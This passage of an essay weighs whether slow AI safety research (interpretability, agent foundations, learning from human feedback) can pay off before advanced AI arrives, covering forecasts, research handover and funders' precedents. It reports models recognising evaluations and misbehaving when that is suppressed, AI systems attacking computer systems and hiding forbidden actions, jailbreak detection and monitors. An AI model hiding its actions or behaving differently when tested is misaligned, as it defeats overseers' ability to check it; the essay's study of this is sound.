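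Ngo makes a broader charge in a 2026 retrospective on the field, arguing that a small group of alignment researchers who planned to work with existing methods, rather than wait for new theory, contributed heavily to the scaling of language models and to ChatGPT. The two leading AI companies both began with alignment as a stated goal. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, has confirmed that OpenAI's safety team did the early scaling work, partly because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. If Ngo is right, the original plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities had roughly the opposite result. One reply is that capabilities were much easier to advance, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that a better strategy was available.

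Neural networks offer no precedent for this kind of cost, in which a safety funder loses by backing a method that works.

### The attempt to explain whole networks

For years Anthropic's interpretability team worked mainly towards a complete understanding of neural networks, hoping to break a network into understandable components and then describe how they interact. People now discover each jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training) only by trial and error. Amodei hoped that developers who could look inside a model might block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

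The obvious components are the individual units, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because a network spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the first network's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers x, and turns it into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. It then has to rebuild x from f. A typical version trains to minimise

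‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty for using more entries. Supporters hoped that each entry would stand for one concept that a person could name. A researcher could then read off the concepts a model was using from the handful of entries that weren't zero.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, so researchers had mostly measured how accurately it rebuilt x with a given number of entries. It was unclear how useful a better score was. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe just takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x.

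Given one harmful and one harmless request, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder entry couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even in its training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

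The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. They had helped the team notice that only the harmless requests in its data included questions, a pattern any detector could have exploited. Removing that pattern also helped the linear probe. Harmful intent may also not be a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could fail this test. Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of course. They cut back their basic research on the method because parallel studies of other tasks had also been disappointing, and because they expected a big step forward in interpretability to be easier to put to use.

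By December 2025 this had grown into a change of strategy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replaces the team's goal of complete reverse-engineering with work on current safety problems, using a measurable task to track each project's progress. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and described itself as "skeptical of ungrounded long-term bets" even if advanced AI is 20 years away. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the best version of the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

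This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible. Competent people also got negative results with neural networks in the 1990s. In a note that Ngo reproduces, a researcher who was a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002 recalls that the lab admired LeCun's results but couldn't replicate them because it could never get the networks to train. The lab turned to methods that had better theory and were easier to train, and found out about ten years later how wrong it had been. Google DeepMind concedes that more ambitious goals might still work with enough time and investment.

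Anthropic's interpretability team changed course a year later. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work that describes models at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

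Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model describes the internal activity in writing, a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt version more accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now bases monitors of its live systems on tools that translate activity into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

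The training of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool does not directly reward descriptions for being true, which is one reason for caution. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced a given phrase. It also argues that once people judge interpretability by its performance on practical tasks, work will survive because it beat a simple alternative, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is an exaggeration to call the original programme dead, and cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how parts of a network work.

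The evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general solution is fairly strong. The evidence against aiming for full explanation is much weaker, because the teams that moved away from that goal did so partly to get results sooner.

### Agent foundations and logical induction

Agent foundations is an older bet with a longer horizon. For most of its history, it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky hoped that alignment would become a new science, with principles as general as those of Newtonian mechanics.

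Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is one of the field's best-known results. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Mathematics settles whether some distant digit of π is a 7, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly say 10%. An AI system that reasons about other programs, or about its own future conclusions, would face this kind of uncertainty all the time.

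Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the claim. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices count as good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market kept pricing claims of the form "this digit is a 7" at 15%, for digit after digit. A trader who sold one share in each claim would collect 0.15 every time and pay out 1 about a tenth of the time, making an average profit of 0.05 per share for ever. The price has to settle at about 10% to prevent this. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can prevent such endless profits for all such traders at once, and that its probabilities become consistent with one another in the long run. Its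 probabilities often reflect a pattern well before the algorithm can prove it. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, but it was meant to show what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty is.

The result succeeded as mathematics, which only required other people to check the proof. Ngo reports similar praise for an earlier 2013 paper on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic. A professor of logic told him that it belonged in every textbook on the subject. But supporters had hoped that results like these would help people build safe AI, and nobody has shown that they do.

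MIRI has largely moved away from agent foundations research. In 2020 it announced that a separate, mostly private research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its agent foundations team left that year. That decision was based on how much time MIRI thought was left, so it is little evidence of what the mathematics could achieve in 50 years.

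### The bet against neural networks

An online critic of MIRI argued that it had "bet heavily against" deep learning and lost heavily. A member of the institute replied that this was true in two ways. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be the approach that reached milestones such as winning at Go. MIRI had also judged that deep learning systems would be too hard to align, so it looked for other kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It expected this search to fail but thought it worth trying.

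The mistake about Go is a problem for the argument from precedent. The organisation most closely associated with long-horizon safety research was itself sceptical of neural networks, so it misjudged the unfashionable programme that people now cite as a model. The judgement that neural networks are too hard to align may still turn out to be right, but companies went ahead with them anyway, and the theory of agents now has to apply to systems that the theory's developers did not have in mind.

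### Ngo's defence of deep concepts

Ngo's retrospective describes a decade in which the field stopped treating alignment as a hard scientific problem and started treating it as a matter of gradually improving existing systems. He thinks this was a mistake, because alignment researchers want to influence systems far beyond any they can study today, and only deep scientific theories have a good record of applying so far beyond the cases that inspired them. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims for such theories, and therefore the only part that is reliably good to promote. He discloses that he now works in agent foundations and that he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

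His best evidence is the early record of the community around MIRI. When most machine learning researchers dismissed worries about advanced AI, that community was discussing whether a trained system might acquire goals different from the ones its training rewarded. Researchers now study that possibility experimentally in real models.

That record supports thinking about AI before anyone can do experiments. It gives weaker support to agent foundations as a mathematical programme, because the ideas that proved most useful were informal. Ngo himself says some of the best-known early papers were straightforward analyses of concepts that fit into a sentence. He thinks the deeper results, including those on decision theory, haven't yet led to work that makes their depth obvious.

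Several commenters are more doubtful about agent foundations. One is an early contributor whose work supplied the main result in a well-known paper on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. This commenter sees little connection between the field and the AI systems companies are now developing, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another suspects that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any simple theory would have to assume away most of what matters.

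Ngo replies that physics also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and biology before Darwin. People who don't yet understand something can't easily tell whether it is messy or only seems so, and he thinks that betting on messiness has often been a terrible idea. He concedes that not every field turned out to be simple. Newton and Darwin are famous because their search succeeded, so these examples show that a simple theory of agents might exist, but not that one is likely.

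Commenters also disagree about whether theory comes before working systems. One pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, although Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist. If alignment develops as steam power did, theorists may do best to start from existing language models. Some already study how networks learn and what makes a system an agent, and Ngo likes this work too. But he counts part of it as agent foundations, and the field's record is harder to assess when people can widen or narrow its definition to include or exclude successes.

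Like human feedback research, agent foundations could advance capabilities as well as safety, because a deep theory of agency could help companies build more capable agents. When a commenter raised this objection, Ngo admitted a gap in his argument. He has intuitions about why conceptual work would help alignment more than capabilities, but says he still needs to explain them.

### The kind of verdict that safety bets get

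Each of these bets produced a clear result. People prefer chatbots trained on human feedback, linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and logical induction is sound mathematics. But informed people still disagree about whether each line of research makes highly capable AI systems safer, which was its purpose.

ImageNet changed the minds of sceptics, whereas most of the people who changed their minds about interpretability and agent foundations had worked on them. A team that gives up its own programme is credible because it has every reason to want the programme to succeed. But Anthropic's team and MIRI both changed course partly because they thought time was short, so their decisions are good evidence about what is worth doing under a deadline but much weaker evidence about what would eventually have worked.

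Learning from human feedback is the bet with the clearest success, but it was hardly a long-horizon bet. The 2017 experiments showed that it could work with only hours of human effort, and customers were using it five years later. Its record is a reason to fund safety ideas that people can try soon, even when most experts think them impractical, but it provides almost no support for waiting decades.

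A funder can still learn from how Google DeepMind's team reached its decision. The team chose a task, said what it expected the autoencoders to do, and compared them with the simplest alternative. Within a few years, it learned that its favourite method was falling short of expectations, although the results didn't settle whether anyone will ever fully explain a neural network. Researchers in agent foundations have rarely made predictions that could be proved wrong in this way, so their field has had neither a clear failure nor a clear success.

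## Whether slow research can pay off before advanced AI arrives

If neural networks had won the ImageNet contest in 2022 instead of 2012, the products that depend on them would have arrived ten years later, with nearly all the same benefits. A late success in alignment could be worth far less, because alignment is meant to prevent harm from AI systems that companies are already trying to build. If researchers find the right method after people have lost control of such a system, nobody will be able to retrain it.

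The deadline for alignment research is the last moment when people could still apply its results, which may come some time after AI first matches human experts. In a comment on Nesov's essay about long-horizon research, David Manheim argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could still be far off at that point, and that aligning the earlier systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem for the later ones. If so, late research could still help. Companies might also be able to keep a misaligned system closely guarded for a few years while they look for something better. But a funder can't count on either possibility, and companies need time to build a new method into their training. Even learning from human feedback, an unusually practical idea, took five years to go from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT.

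### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Well-informed people's timelines, their forecasts of when AI will match or exceed the best human experts, differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the first milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

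Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. Simple extrapolations of recent trends then gave them dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The group's dates had also moved in April, when the AI Futures Project's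 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Of all these forecasts, this is the closest to a direct estimate of the deadline for slow research. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

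Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed supply of chips and data. If AI systems can do this, a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to put much weight on that possibility.

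Expert surveys give even later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

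Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For example, the institute's own survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Forecasters who underestimate progress over 18 months may still be right about 2050, but it would be rash to plan on having until then.

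### The chance of maturing in time

Suppose a long-horizon bet has the same chance of maturing every year, and the median wait is 26 years, as it was from the backpropagation paper to ImageNet. The chance that it matures within t years is

1 − (1/2)^(t/26)

which comes to about 2.6% for one year, 8% for 3 years and 31% for 14 years, the time left until Erdil's median date.

These numbers are optimistic because the 26 years come from a research programme that succeeded, and are counted from a point when a working method was already in print. A programme that hasn't reached that stage probably has longer to wait, and some programmes never mature.

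The formula also ignores any work that people have already done. A programme in its twentieth year has the same chance of maturing next year as one that started yesterday. That might be right if researchers are hunting for a single insight that could come at any time. Most research has to proceed in some order, though, since nobody can test a theory before somebody has stated it. Suppose instead that a bet needs two discoveries, and that work on the second can't start until the first is complete. If each has a median wait of about 11 years, the median for the pair is again 26 years, but the chance of an early success is very different:

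| Deadline | One discovery needed | Two needed, neither made | Two needed, first already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (1 year) | 3% | 0.2% | 6% |
| End of 2029 (3 years) | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| End of 2040 (14 years) | 31% | 23% | 59% |
| End of 2050 (24 years) | 47% | 46% | 79% |

Whether the bet needs one discovery or two hardly matters if advanced AI is 24 years away, but it matters a great deal if advanced AI is 3 years away, as does whether the first discovery has already been made. A funder who expects a short deadline should therefore worry less about how long such programmes usually take than about which discoveries this one still lacks. More money would only partly help, because a larger team can try more things at once but can't take the second step before the first.

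### Whether alignment could surprise people too

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. People worried about AI often use stories like this to argue that powerful AI might be much closer than it feels. If breakthroughs are that hard to predict, alignment breakthroughs must be too, and researchers who feel decades away from a solution may be a year away.

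This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that alignment research will fail, but it is weak against the deadline objection, because the one-discovery model already assumes that breakthroughs are unpredictable. In that model, the yearly chance of success is constant, so success can come at any time without warning, but the chance of it coming within three years is still only 8%.

AI capability is easier to predict than alignment. Capability has measurable trends that people can extrapolate, and recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. Alignment has no agreed measure, which makes it harder to rule out either a breakthrough next year or a wait of a century. A breakthrough would also help only if people recognised it, and it may not have a demonstration as conclusive as the Wright brothers' first flight.

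### Handing unfinished research to AI

Nesov's better answer is that human researchers don't need to finish their research, because they would hand it over to AI systems able to continue it.

Nesov argues that AI systems will at some point be able to do alignment research, alone or with human help, and that somebody will have to tell them what to work on. People can direct them well only towards lines of research that somebody already understands to some extent. Where nobody has made a start, people will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what is worth studying. So even a hopelessly incomplete theory is useful, because it lets people write better instructions. Nesov concludes that researchers should make as much partial progress as they can in the years, or months, before AI takes over the work. This conclusion doesn't depend on long timelines having a significant probability.

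In the model, handover can greatly raise the chance that a bet matures in time. If research goes at its normal speed for two years and ten times as fast in the third, a bet with a three-year deadline gets twelve years' worth of work, and its chance of maturing in time rises from 8% to 27%.

Much of the field already hopes for some form of handover. Christiano told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. If that is the plan, it seems sensible to give those systems some research to start from.

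An obvious weakness of the plan is that the AI systems doing the research may themselves be misaligned. One commenter on Nesov's essay dismissed the argument as "just cope", partly for this reason. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace their researchers, and expect that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. A misaligned system might still do honest work on problems where people can check every answer. Bowkis and colleagues argued that where people can't, even well-meaning AI systems could make errors that nobody catches.

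### Who decides what the AI systems study

In the most popular reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argues that unfinished research is useful only if AI systems take it up. The leaders of AI companies will probably decide what their systems work on, or let the systems decide. If those leaders don't respect a line of research, the systems are unlikely to pursue it, and nearly all the human work on it will have been wasted. Jurkovic concludes that researchers should spend much of their effort on becoming credible and on agreeing how their work is supposed to help. Jurkovic also recommends that they build the credentials to get hired as supervisors of AI researchers, and put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap.

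This is a problem for the argument from precedent. Barto and Sutton could pursue unfashionable research because they did the work themselves. A theorist who plans to hand the work over to AI systems needs the people who control those systems to think it worthwhile, so being unfashionable is a serious handicap.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks Jurkovic is focusing on the wrong people. He argues that no company has much of a lead over its rivals, and that if even one of them sells access to a model close to the best, researchers outside the companies can use it for whatever research they like, as they already do. On this view, they should learn to use AI systems productively as researchers instead of trying to win over executives.

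Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else, and would use more of it for their own research once AI could do that research well. The outcome depends on whether alignment keeps up with capabilities, and an outside group that works ten times faster than before may still fall behind a company that works a hundred times faster. Wentworth doubted that computing power would be what limits alignment research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberattacks or starting rival businesses, and that if progress speeds up, a model 90 days behind the best could be much weaker.

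Wentworth's answer holds as long as researchers can buy access to strong models and their programme doesn't need vast amounts of computing power. Agent foundations probably needs less computing power than most safety research, but its researchers can't control whether strong models remain available to buy.

### A tenfold loss and the danger of bad ideas

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agrees that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but estimates that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. The estimate is not based on a calculation, but it is consistent with the model above, in which moving the deadline from 14 years to 3 cuts a bet's chance of maturing by a factor of about 4 if it needs one discovery and about 14 if it needs two. Handing unfinished work to AI researchers should reduce this loss.

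The main reason for the estimate is that time spent on deep theory can't go to monitoring and testing current models or working on policy. For a researcher who could do either kind of work equally well, a tenfold loss would rule out theory unless theory had started out ten times as valuable. But many theorists would be mediocre at policy.

Charbel-Raphaël also suspects motivated reasoning, because people who have invested years in theory would naturally welcome an argument that it stays valuable however short the timelines. They might, but people with good reasons to believe the argument would welcome it too, so welcoming it doesn't show that their reasoning is motivated.

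The most worrying objection is that the theory may be wrong. If today's agent foundations research is fundamentally mistaken, handing it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to give them less guidance of higher quality. In Chen and colleagues' study, human ideas did not improve the AI agents' results. This suggests that human guidance may help less than Nesov hopes, but also that it does less damage, since agents that can measure their results can abandon a bad idea. But people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks, which was also a form of guidance. In a field without benchmarks, agents could elaborate a mistaken theory for a long time before anything showed that it was wrong.

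### What AI can take over in mathematics

Handover is most plausible where a computer can check the result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

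The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of a public library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code exactly matches that statement, and several separately written programs confirmed that the reasoning is valid.

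None of this required anyone to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check that found no errors, then began explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language with AI help. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

The proof gives Nesov some support, because it relied on a great deal of human work. *No. 035*, a digest of news about AI in science (Torres, 2026), cites a Quanta report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Much of what the proof needed came from mathematicians who never came near a proof themselves.

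Something similar has happened on a smaller scale in safety research. Resolution, an AI safety start-up, wanted a computer-checked version of a theorem that singular learning theory depends on. The theory relates how a network's error changes with its weights to how well the network handles new data. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher and some AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that broke the job into small steps and closely followed the existing literature. Agents then carried out the plan in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the theory. This also supports Wentworth's view, since Resolution didn't need the leaders of a large AI company to be interested in the theorem.

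In both cases, people could state exactly what they wanted before the AI began. Researchers in agent foundations often can't do this, because nobody knows which definitions would fit real AI systems, and a proof checker can't settle that.

Finding the right concepts can be most of the work in both mathematics and AI research. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a favourite theorem whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Charlie O'Neill, a guest in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), separates research with a clear target from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the target in advance. According to 张's account of the episode, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill's example of open-ended science was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford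 at OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Optimising game-playing programs would never have led to GPT. Nobody knows whether AI systems can make such leaps.

Conceptual work may therefore be both the hardest part to hand over to AI and the part people most need to do first. If AI can soon prove almost anything people can state, a theorist with two years left should spend them on definitions and on questions with checkable answers, and leave most of the proofs for later. A commenter on Nesov's essay similarly thinks that the most useful things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence on whether it will ultimately work. Christiano's heuristic arguments are further along in this respect than agent foundations, because researchers could check the estimates against small networks.

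Another commenter compares the situation to research on ageing. AI might analyse the data very quickly, but people still have to grow old to produce it, so somebody should be collecting it now. Safety research has less of this kind of work than medicine does, but one example would be recording how deployed systems change over several years.

### Whether short timelines deserve most of the effort

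*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, disputes the argument that everyone should plan for short timelines because they are the most dangerous and the fewest people are prepared for them. It separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, which is how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario came about. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

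Longer timelines give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had time to act, so there might be less left for the community to do.

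Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early and rapid transition makes a handful of people more likely to end up with most of the power. It would also be 55–90% more valuable than in the 2045 scenario, mainly because authoritarian governments would have gained influence by then. Work focused on 2027 would have to lower the risk of takeover by more than about 1.5 percentage points to do more good than work that lowers it by one point in 2035.

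Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once might manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to found organisations or train people. The 2035 scenario therefore looks better for funders, especially if they can pay for AI researchers over a long period. Forethought calls the note rough, and the percentages depend on guesses about world politics where reasonable people could guess the opposite. The percentages also don't account for how likely each scenario is. A funder who agrees with Lifland and colleagues might think the 2027 scenario is several times more likely than the 2035 one, which would easily outweigh a 50% difference in value.

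Forethought warns that some work for long timelines will suffer if funders concentrate on short timelines now and turn to slower work later, if there turns out to be time. This is clearly true of research that has to go through several stages in order, since each year of delay in starting pushes back the results by a year.

### Spreading bets across timelines

Manheim complains that people treat the outcome they think most likely as if it were certain, and so undervalue research that would matter a lot in other cases. Suppose a funder gives 80% probability to a 3-year deadline and 20% to a 14-year one. In the model, research that needs one discovery then has about a 12% chance of maturing in time, and half of that chance comes from the longer deadline. If the research needs two discoveries, the chance is about 6%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the longer deadline. The funder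 could reasonably pay for slow research while expecting AI to arrive before it is finished, provided most of the budget went to work that could help within three years.

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* applies this reasoning to the most extreme case. If nothing people could do soon would reduce the danger, then long-term research is the best option however short the timelines are. The argument is valid, but its assumption is false if even one near-term method helps a little. The essay doesn't accept the assumption either, arguing that people have hardly begun to try near-term approaches, and it recommends funding a variety of projects.

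The deadline may also move. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but they urge companies to do so, with an international agreement to follow. If a pause turned a 3-year deadline into a 13-year one, the chance that a one-discovery bet matures in time would rise from 8% to 29%. A pause would be much less useful if the people who understood the slow programmes had all already left for other work.

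## What funders say about rare large successes, and which precedents they cite

If a funder pays for slow research but expects advanced AI to arrive before the research is finished, they have accepted that the money will probably achieve nothing. Some philanthropists accept such odds as a policy known as hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail and expecting a few large successes to outweigh the failures. The phrase comes from a 2016 essay that Holden Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy, a longtime major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. The essay's case for risky research doesn't depend on the history of machine learning.

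### The case for expecting most grants to fail

Karnofsky starts from expected value, the average result of a choice when each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose one $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented

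so Karnofsky considers the two equally promising. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would be valuable enough.

Karnofsky also thinks risky grants will often do more good than safer ones. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or answer to voters, so they can fund ideas that companies and governments avoid. Venture capitalists make most of their money from a few enormous successes. If a proposal has strong evidence and expert approval, somebody else has probably funded it. He therefore thinks a funder looking for large successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant in writing.

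Karnofsky would worry if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with Open Philanthropy, but where experts disagree, he thinks a funder should learn enough to take a side. He also thinks funders should ask how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. He admits that a funder who works this way will look overconfident and will sometimes be overconfident.

This is close to the weaker conclusion of the argument from precedent, that expert scorn doesn't refute a research programme. Karnofsky reaches this view without mentioning neural networks.

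### The precedents funders choose

The essay gives three historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that people often credit with saving more than a billion lives. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which was highly controversial at the time. Conservative donors in the US spent heavily on changing how the legal profession thinks, though they couldn't predict whether they would succeed.

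Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the essay, keeps the Green Revolution and the pill as examples but replaces the legal movement with the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, a charity, funded Jonas Salk's work on the vaccine although many scientists were sceptical. The page also describes some of the funder's own hits. In 2017 it began supporting David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins using machine learning methods that were still unproven in that field. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other grants went to campaigns for building more housing in American cities and to groups that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

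Neural networks and reinforcement learning appear on neither list. The closest example is Baker's laboratory, whose best-known tools are neural networks. But Baker already led the field of protein design, and the grant came five years after ImageNet, so it funded a new use of a method that most of its sceptics had already accepted.

The page also names no AI safety grant among its hits or disappointments, even though Open Philanthropy made AI safety a high priority in 2016. The disappointments it names include genetic technology for fighting malaria and advocacy for pandemic preparedness. The page gives only examples, so the omission doesn't show that the funder thinks its safety grants achieved nothing. But the omission is unsurprising if safety grants seldom produce a result that people can confidently call a hit or a miss.

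Most of the precedents did produce such a result. Farmers could weigh their harvests, doctors could count polio cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and researchers can check whether a designed protein folds into the intended shape. The conservative legal movement is harder to judge, because people who agree that it changed American law disagree about whether the change was good. Karnofsky says the three examples illustrate the size of an effect, not whether it was positive. A safety funder has to consider both, because safety research can have large harmful effects, as critics say learning from human feedback did.

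### Who cites neural networks

Few organisations that pay for safety research seem to publicly argue from precedent. CIFAR would have the best claim to do so, because it offered Hinton a fellowship in 1987. *Reach 2025*, a CIFAR profile of Hinton (Do, 2025), calls the rise of neural networks "a testament to playing the long game".

CIFAR now funds safety research as well. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the Canadian government gave CIFAR C$27 million in 2024 to run part of a new AI safety institute's research programme, and that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in the first year. CIFAR also backs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund set up by UK AISI, the government institute where Bowkis and colleagues work. The fund has announced its first 60 grants. When CIFAR (2024) announced the Canadian programme, it said that businesses were reluctant to adopt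 AI they didn't trust and that Canadian researchers already had expertise in problems such as detecting AI-generated content, but it didn't mention its bet on Hinton.

A column in Communications of the ACM cites the history of neural networks as evidence that "research is a long game", but it is about research in general.

AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment team, comes closer to applying the history to safety. In a 2023 post, it argued that approaches based on the brain had generally worked for AI capabilities and would probably work for safety too. That argument supports looking to neuroscience for ideas, but it doesn't address whether to wait decades for results. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's case for supporting a group that backs speculative safety research, argues instead that existing institutions neglect such work and that it might matter a great deal in some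 of the worst scenarios.

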